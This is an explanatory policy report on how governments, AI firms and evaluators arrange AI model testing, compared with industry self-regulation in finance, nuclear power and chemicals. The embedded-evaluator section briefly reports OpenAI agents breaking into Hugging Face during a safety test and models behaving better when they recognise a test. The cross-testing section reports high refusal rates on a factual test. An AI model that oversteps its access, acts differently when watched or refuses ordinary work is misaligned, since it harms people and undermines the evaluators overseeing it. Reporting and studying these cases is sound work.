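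The table compares the two documents on some of the main points.

| Subject | February 2026 | July 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a test | Agreed: decide it in advance | Detailed steps for defining what to measure and choosing a test |
| Getting the best out of a model | Agreed: match the effort to the purpose | Rules for separating questions and recording each change |
| Languages and cultures | Agreed: take them into account | No specific advice |
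| Whether tests need a theory of how harm would occur | Open | Such theories can help justify a test that measures a risk only indirectly |
| What to test first when money is short | Open | Still open |
| What to publish and what to keep secret | Open | Advice on keeping records, but no general rule on secrecy |
| How flexible report templates should be | Open | Not covered |
| How to test whole AI systems, beyond the model itself | Open | Out of scope |

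Three institutes addressed some of the open questions in their own names, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test is meant to inform. An institute can publish its own paper without the others' approval, but the paper doesn't commit the other nine to anything.

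### Did consensus keep the verdicts out?

None of these documents sets a level of danger at which a government should act, or assesses whether a particular model is safe. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The ten governments may have been able to agree only on technical matters, or technical matters may have had to come first.

The pilot supports the second explanation. Governments could hardly apply a common limit while their institutes disagreed by more than six points about the same model. Before the network's members had tried to agree on anything, Adan and colleagues had also advised it to avoid the question of acceptable risk, which they considered a question of values, unsuited to a meeting of technical experts. CSIS suggested that the institutes could develop a common measure and let each government choose its own limit, and if that was the plan, the lack of verdicts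 was deliberate.

The members began with a wider agenda. In 2024 their four priorities included common approaches to interpreting tests, and they also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as being "actionable". By July 2026, interpretation, agents and the testing of safeguards were all out of scope, even though the last two had been the subjects of the two largest joint exercises. The omission of agents may be temporary, because the members plan to work on them next, but they have no similar plan for interpretation.

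The members were probably right to start with method, but that doesn't explain why they later dropped part of their original programme. Adan and colleagues had warned that members with different priorities might "end up settling for the lowest common denominator". That may have happened, but without public drafts or minutes, outsiders can't know whether anyone blocked a stronger text. Changes of government and policy, above all in the United States, could have narrowed the agenda under any voting rule. A majority vote would not have achieved much by itself either, because the network cannot make an outvoted government apply a limit it has rejected.

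### American interests and China's absence

When the network published its points of agreement, the US government issued its own account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The government said its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. It wanted technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". The British account of the same agreement does not mention national interests.

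This was a blunter statement of an existing aim. CSIS had argued in 2024 that the network would let the United States shape rules that mostly affect American companies, particularly by working alongside the EU's AI Office, which was about to write detailed requirements for developers. Choices about testing methods can also affect those developers, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up outside test conditions. An international view of what those terms mean could influence what companies have to do.

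The United States can also shape a text by supplying the first draft, which is less visible than a veto. It said that the February agreement reflected much of its centre's work, including a draft guide to automated testing. The July document builds on that guide and refers readers to it throughout. The other members may simply have thought it was a good draft, and nothing public suggests that they accepted it reluctantly.

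China does not belong to the network, although it is one of the two leading AI powers. Adan and colleagues thought it could become a non-voting associate, or that individual Chinese organisations such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used testing platform, could attend as observers. They noted that Britain had invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at its 2023 AI summit. The American delegation has promised to counter authoritarian influence, so it seems unlikely to support even partial membership.

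The members can partly work around China's absence. They have enough Chinese speakers to test models in Mandarin and Cantonese, and they can run any open-weight Chinese model. But they can't compare scores with a Chinese government institute, as Singapore did with the American institute, so an error that all ten members share could go unnoticed. A common method that China had no part in designing would also do little to settle a dispute over a Chinese model.

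### A coalition without the two leading powers

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement on controlling frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led the initiative. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but the United States and China did not.

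The signatories asked for measures that the testing network has avoided, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU all signed, so at least half of the network's members have called for mandatory testing, a subject their joint technical papers leave out. However, a prime minister can take such positions more freely than a testing institute can.

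A leader who disliked this statement could decline to sign it but could not block it. That made a stronger text possible, but without the United States and China, which matter most because they have most of the leading developers. Countries such as Norway or Kenya can regulate those developers only through what they sell or do there. The EU has more influence because its market is large and its AI Office has legal powers over developers. For the other signatories, the call for mandatory testing is mostly a request to companies and governments outside the group.

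They may get further with incident reporting. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote on 28 October that he had joined an online meeting of the group. He suggested that interested countries start with a pilot programme for sharing reports securely, including reports of near misses, which airlines also study. News coverage of the meeting gave no start date or list of participants.

Such a pilot doesn't need every country to join, because ten countries can learn from one another's reports even if twenty others stay away. Wong also spoke of lessons from governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models. A hospital in Singapore could report that an AI agent had deleted patient records, and it wouldn't have to ask the agent's American developer first. The hospital would know what went wrong on its own computers, but would often need the developer's records to find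 out why.

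## How do AI firms agree to be tested, and what can they refuse?

AI firms let outsiders test their models under voluntary agreements. No law requires a developer to bring in an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although the EU's AI Act recommends it for large developers. A firm can therefore bargain over which model the testers see, how closely they can examine it, how long they have and what they may publish.

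AI firms have agreed to four kinds of testing arrangement. A government institute may test a model under an agreement with its developer, or a private evaluator may do so under a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 they promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the model | What testers can see | When they test | What they can publish | If the firm refuses |
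|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The firm supplies it | Often a version with few or no safeguards | Before and after release | Some results; others stay secret | The institute can test only what the public can use |
| Outside evaluator under contract | The firm | Whatever the contract allows | Often in the last two weeks before release | Depends on the contract | The firm can release the model anyway |
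| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator can follow models as they develop | Roughly what an employee sees | Continuously | No common rule yet | The evaluator has no right of entry |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange, 2025 | The two firms, by agreement | Released models with some filters off | After release | Each firm published its own findings | The other firm would probably have refused too |

### Government institutes

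The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

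That is much more than a paying customer gets. But CAISI did not state in its announcement how long it has with each model, whether it can choose the version or what it may publish. Later, in August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Until such terms are published, outsiders can't check whether firms keep to them.

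A firm that refuses testing by CAISI faces no announced penalty. But one day before the May agreements, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering compulsory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Firms may have signed partly to make compulsory review look unnecessary.

CAISI itself depends on the goodwill of the government it belongs to. Tom's Hardware notes that Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis, and that one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, cited unnamed sources who said staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office.

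A firm might hesitate to give technical staff an unprotected model if it expects the findings to reach politicians it is fighting. In Anthropic's case, though, a serious dispute did not end the testing relationship. The company renegotiated its testing agreement while it had two unresolved lawsuits with the government, after the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, leading firms supported government testing of models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute access to models before release. They suffered no penalty for the delay. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both. Neither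 institute had the power to stop a release.

### Four days to test a model

Private evaluators have even less power over the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days, according to a SecureBio disclosure found by NPR. Several evaluators have adopted a standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

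Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

Evaluators have little power to bargain over testing time, even though there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world and scarce specialists can usually set their terms. A developer can release its model without any outside review, while an evaluator that refuses the developer's terms learns nothing about the model. If all the evaluators insisted on 20 days, a firm that wanted an outside report for its reputation would have to agree. That arrangement would be vulnerable, because an evaluator willing to accept four days would get the work.

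AEF-1 lets readers see when a test was short, though it can't lengthen the test. Evaluators that follow it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, so a reader of SecureBio's report can judge how much weight to give it. Without these answers, the public often has to rely on the "system card", the report that a firm issues with a new model, which may mention an outside test without explaining how the testers reached their result.

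If developers can keep evaluation reports private, the published reports can give a misleading picture even when each one is accurate. Suppose that evaluators assess ten models and three do badly. If the developers withhold those three reports, the public sees only seven good results. A contract signed before anyone knows the results, giving the evaluator the right to publish them, would avoid this.

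Evaluators may also soften their conclusions to keep their access. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies but doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses when running their products. It has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on friendly terms with the companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a firm with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such partnership on 18 September 2026, with the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the firm builds and releases them, and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity.

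Embedding an evaluator in a firm reduces the firm's control over the test. Under a contract, the firm can choose which version to submit and wait until shortly before release to submit it. An embedded evaluator can notice a worrying result months earlier, or ask why the firm dropped a planned test.

Earlier access could also help with harm that occurs before release. 李 recounts that during one safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. An evaluator who arrives two weeks before a model goes on sale may be too late to examine how the firm has been using it internally. Embedding evaluators might also help with models that recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that evaluators and an OpenAI researcher described publicly in 2026. A model has fewer clues that it is being assessed when evaluators watch it do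 ordinary work.

Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and it picked Accenture for in-house safety evaluation. Accenture already has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, according to NPR, and neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a letter that more than 100 AI researchers published on the day of the announcement. They wrote that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture seems to fail.

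They also opposed payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Nothing public suggests that an unfavorable report would reduce the fee, but an evaluator that hopes for more work may still be reluctant to write one. Anthropic says that in the long run governments or a pooled fund should pay for evaluations.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids direct payment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The Straits Times had earlier reported that METR would use its own funding. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, because excluding everyone who has worked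 with AI developers would exclude much of the expertise.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to hide a problem by choosing a friendly evaluator, provided they all see the same things and can publish separately. Embedded evaluators still have no common standards for what they should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in September. Anthropic also argues, reasonably, that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, but somebody then has to decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

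OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's deal with Anthropic is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers as well. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. If every developer relied on the same two or three evaluators, a mistake in their methods could affect the whole industry.

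### When two rivals tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different arrangement in the early summer of 2025. Each ran its in-house safety tests on models that the other had already released. The testers used the other company's developer API, with some of the usual filters switched off.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

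A rival firm has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. Because its own models are being examined at the same time, it might avoid unfair tests, or both firms might go easy on each other. One exchange isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on each other's models on 27 August 2025. By then, each had released a newer model. Neither had seen the other's training records or unreleased systems, and they probably would not have agreed to share them. Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to its models over an alleged breach of its commercial terms, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. Rivals can evidently separate general access from access for safety testing, but a tester still depends on its competitor choosing to do so.

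### Joining a body without opening a model

An AI developer can belong to the Frontier Model Forum without submitting a model to anyone. In 2023 the four founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy advanced models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. The forum itself defines which models qualify. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum aims to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge and support the use of AI for social problems, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). None of these aims gives it the power to inspect a member. In its first months the forum agreed on a common definition of red teaming (deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour) and began work on a process for members to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

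The forum's member companies support it financially. In 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors also committed just over $10 million to a separate fund for independent safety research. An outside institute administers the fund. The sum is about 1% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation through its partnership with Accenture. The fund could still be valuable because it lets researchers develop tests without working for the firm whose model they will eventually test.

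The NIST AI Consortium is much larger and easier to join. NIST set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST widened the group's purpose to cover AI innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American technology, and called for new members. Any organisation with relevant technical skills can send a letter of interest. NIST accepts complete applications in the order they arrive, and each member signs a cooperative research agreement.

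Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST did not need a unanimous vote to redirect the consortium because each organisation could decide for itself whether to accept the new purpose. This works well when members contribute knowledge and one can leave without the others having to pay more.

The consortium has six task groups. One prepares "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST will hand to private standards organisations. Others work on measuring AI systems, documenting them and assessing risks in chemistry and biology. These groups can influence how people test models, but membership doesn't oblige a developer to provide a model for testing.

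### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety standards body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has confirmed that the work is under way, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), but little else about the plan is official. Demis Hassabis, whose July proposal led to the plan, had written that industry would probably have to provide most of the money because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power.

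The other details come from anonymous accounts. The talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The founders hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had announced no launch, so the body was still a plan, but it was not behind schedule.

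李 lists four proposed tasks:

- Supporting tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model.
- Writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Turning the firms' existing voluntary promises into specific practices.
- Setting qualifications for outside auditors and the organisations they work for.

The third task may be the most useful. A firm that promises to test for dangerous hacking skills can keep its word with a one-day test of a heavily filtered model. A practice standard could specify at least how long testing must last, which version of the model the firm must test and when it must test again, so that others could tell if the firm had broken its promise.

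Whether the authority should run tests itself is an open question. Some members of the working group thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they wanted to add further tests to CAISI's. Others could object to the duplication. If the authority ran tests, it would need access to its founders' unreleased models, and competitors might worry about who else could see the results. If it only set standards, it would depend on auditors that the tested firms may be paying.

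Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. The authority did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first, but its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how a private body could impose standards on a firm that had never joined. Large customers could insist on compliance, or a government could adopt the standards, but the authority would not make those decisions.

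Enforcement is the largest gap, because the founders have not set out any enforcement powers for the authority. It could expel a member that refuses a test, but the founders may hesitate to expel one of only three firms that give the authority its importance.

The founders' reported candidates for senior posts show how small the field is. One possible scientific adviser is Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which already evaluates Anthropic from the inside. Another is Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both have obvious expertise, but if Barnes took the post while still running METR, she could help set the qualifications for auditors while METR worked as one. 李 cautions that the group had not contacted everyone on its list. 金融界 reports that the group had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

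The founders originally wanted a body with government involvement. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to anonymous accounts that 李 relays. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two accounts are compatible, but it is uncertain how much the chief executives' opposition contributed to the failure.

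Huang said on the record in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. Neither he nor Zuckerberg had a vote on the executive order, but if the anonymous accounts are right, their opposition worked much like a veto because the administration did not want to proceed over their objections. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Without a government partner, the three no longer needed Meta's or Nvidia's consent to start, but they lost the most likely source of authority over either company.

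### The White House Accord

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump five days after The Information described the planned authority. According to the National Law Review, the signatories accept four layers of control. Each firm should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator test the system, and have an independent board committee follow up any problems.

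The document is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and no agency supervises it. Firms can choose their own auditors, who don't have to meet any qualification or publish their reports. A signatory could therefore hire an auditor it knows well, keep a critical report private and still claim to have complied.

On 3 December the signatories and the administration agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make it easier to notice if a firm does nothing, but they don't help anyone tell whether it has done the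 work badly.

Anthropic had already met much of the auditing commitment before the dates were set. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that the companies' promises go little further than earlier ones, and that their agreement to meet regularly on standards could matter more. Such meetings might let them coordinate on safety with less fear of competition law.

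### The Paris call

Governments and firms signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, and it covers more subjects than the Accord. In the published text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which the Accord does not require.

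The promise to accept outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A firm that already gives evaluators four days could argue that it doesn't need to change anything. The signatories also promise to follow the safety standards of national authorities, but that requires little in a country that has not set any.

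Sources differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine firms, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit report six countries and ten firms. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which may have joined slightly later, since the call remains open to new signatories. Stanciuc also includes Sakana AI, whose absence from the Dutch list is harder to explain.

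The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no common limits on acceptable risk, a subject the governments' testing network has avoided too.

The table shows how differently some leading firms have consented. The CAISI column covers agreements announced by May 2026.

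| Firm | CAISI testing | White House Accord | Paris call | Founder of the planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No |

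Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column of the table. Meta accepted an auditor of its own choosing under the Accord but had not announced an agreement for CAISI to test its models. Meta may object more to government involvement than to testing itself, although the table alone can't establish that.

### Is voluntary access better than none, or better than law?

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it is faster than legislation. The Accord's signatories committed to having auditors within about three months, while the American bills to make CAISI permanent had not passed by May. A detailed law might also become outdated quickly. The National Law Review suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests would last longer than rules about how to build a model.

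Firms may also show more to a tester they trust. Developers have given CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and Anthropic lets METR's staff work almost as employees. A company that expected every document to become evidence against it might write less down and send its lawyers to meetings with evaluators. This is a serious argument for keeping some testing cooperative, even if a law eventually requires testing.

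Still, the comparison is with a law that doesn't exist, so nobody knows how much access it would have secured. Voluntary access is also uneven: under the same system, Anthropic let METR in, while SecureBio got only four days with Astra. A good test of embedded evaluation will come when an evaluator publishes something that seriously embarrasses its host. If the firm still gives the evaluator access afterwards, the supporters' case will be much stronger.

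Kokotajlo wants the law to settle both whether firms must accept outside evaluation and how extensive it must be. The extent matters as much as the requirement, because a law that only required firms to hire an evaluator would leave them in control of the testing time, the model tested and the report. A government could set those terms without taking over the testing.

Other critics worry more about competitors than about the public. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American firms of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 reports similar fears that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models who had no part in writing its rules.

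Suppose that hospitals and banks buy only from developers that meet the authority's standards, and that assessing one model costs €5 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a firm with €10 billion, but 25% for a firm with €20 million. The founders could create this disparity without intending to, and the tests might be worth their cost. But the founders would have less reason than a small rival to look for a cheaper method.

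A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would exempt most small firms, at least until their models improved, but it would not give them a say in where the threshold is set or what happens above it. Gomez wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris call, so it is at least willing to promise outside testing under rules that its larger rivals did not write alone.

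## How have inspection bodies run by their own industry worked elsewhere?

An AI developer can stay out of the planned standards authority and keep selling its models, but a US brokerage that stays out of FINRA, the founders' model for the authority, has to give up most of its business. Two other industries fall between these extremes. A nuclear operator that defied its industry's inspectors would put its insurance at risk, while a chemical company that neglected its trade association's safety code risked losing its membership at worst.

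### FINRA and the law behind it

FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority) is a private non-profit corporation that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires firms that trade securities for the public to register with a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and to join a registered securities association. FINRA is the only such association open to ordinary brokers. A narrow exemption from joining covers firms that trade only on exchanges they belong to.

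Membership was voluntary when Congress authorised these associations in 1938, but members could deny other firms the discounts that dealers gave one another, which gave many dealers a reason to join. From the 1960s the SEC directly supervised firms that had not joined. Congress ended that alternative in 1983, and nearly all brokers have had to be members since.

FINRA can fine, censure, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar a person from working for any member. Its rules require members and their staff to supply records and testimony, so a brokerage that refuses to hand over emails about a suspicious trade breaks them even if the trade was innocent. If the firm keeps refusing, FINRA can expel it, and the firm can then no longer legally trade for the public.

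FINRA's fines depend on the same threat, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it cannot sue to collect them. Working brokers pay because FINRA can end their careers, but someone who has already left the industry has much less reason to.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and can cancel or reduce its penalties. A firm that disagrees with the SEC's decision can appeal to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because it doubted that a private body could lawfully use so much power without the government's approval.

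An AI authority that copied FINRA's rulebook without this law would be much weaker. If Birch, from the invented body, joined and then refused to submit its new model, the authority could expel it, but Birch could sell the model the next day and would no longer have to pay dues. A small developer that thought the founders had written the rules to suit themselves would have no regulator like the SEC to complain to. The authority could also face competition claims. Courts have shielded much of FINRA's work from such claims because the SEC supervises it, but three AI companies that agreed to punish a fourth would not have that protection. Members could sign a contract to pay damages for refusing a test, but it would bind only the firms that signed.

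Congress could fill some of these gaps. Under Hassabis's proposal, passing the tests would eventually become a condition of deployment, much as membership became a condition of doing business for brokers in 1983. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. That would give evaluators a right of entry, but somebody must also be able to act on a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies would need to be required to fix the faults evaluators find.

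### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), which counts 27 members. They paid most of its $81.6 million budget that year, through dues based on how many sites and reactors each had.

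An operator accepts regular inspection as part of membership, so it does not negotiate each visit as AI developers do with outside evaluators. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 INPO employees and engineers on loan from other utilities visits the plant. They watch staff at work and in a control-room simulator, and compare what they see with objectives that INPO and the industry wrote together, which are often stricter than the law. The team then reports the plant's strengths and weaknesses, the utility commits to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether it made them.

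INPO also rates each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). It gives the rating privately to the utility's chief executive. A chief executive who ignores a poor rating can expect a call from the head of INPO, who may then go to the utility's board of directors. Chief executives also meet at an annual conference, with 100% participation according to a presentation published by CSIS. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face others whose own plants would suffer if that plant had an accident.

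The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that this pressure can be strong but slow. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO's president sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO helped force a change that a regulator might have found difficult to order, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

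INPO's last resort is to suspend a member. It had never done so by 2007, but it warned that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. The utilities have told INPO to share its evaluation reports with their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which looks for anything that might affect whether it can cover a plant. INPO's former president James Ellis listed insurance rates among the ways to hold members to account, along with numerical grades and industry pressure. Federal rules require nuclear operators to carry insurance, so they can't treat losing it as a minor business cost.

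The NRC stands behind this system and can fine an operator or close its plant. INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read the INPO evaluations but could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. This separation is meant to let plant staff speak frankly to INPO without giving the regulator evidence to use against the plant. But INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of any defect that federal rules require a utility to report.

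Confidentiality can keep safety problems from the public. GAO found about 12 instances in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's warnings were not public, so people living near the plants might not learn of the problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants and accused the NRC of leaving problems unaddressed in all eight areas that INPO had evaluated.

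### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved a great deal, according to INPO's own figures. In the early 1980s, the typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

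It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that this is typical of self-regulation in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms adopt a programme at once. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Utilities replaced worn equipment, some weak plants closed, and the deregulation of electricity markets gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running.

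INPO's ratings also don't show whether it improved plants' performance. The number of plants in the top two categories stayed roughly constant while INPO raised its standards, which is consistent with progress but doesn't measure it. The results of its narrower programmes are inconclusive too. The number of serious failures in plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, so INPO began sending specialists to examine generators in 2004. The trend had stabilised by 2007. The visits may have helped, but an unusually bad run of failures often ends by itself.

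INPO's inspections also missed things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO's teams visited the plant and the NRC's resident inspectors worked there. INPO then wrote a case study on the plant's weak safety culture, had every other US plant act on its recommendations, and checked that they did. INPO is probably best at making all operators learn from one operator's close call. This has likely made the plants safer, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

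### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The researcher Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous. The industry's main American association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

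Responsible Care lists more than 100 management practices, but originally set no targets for results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

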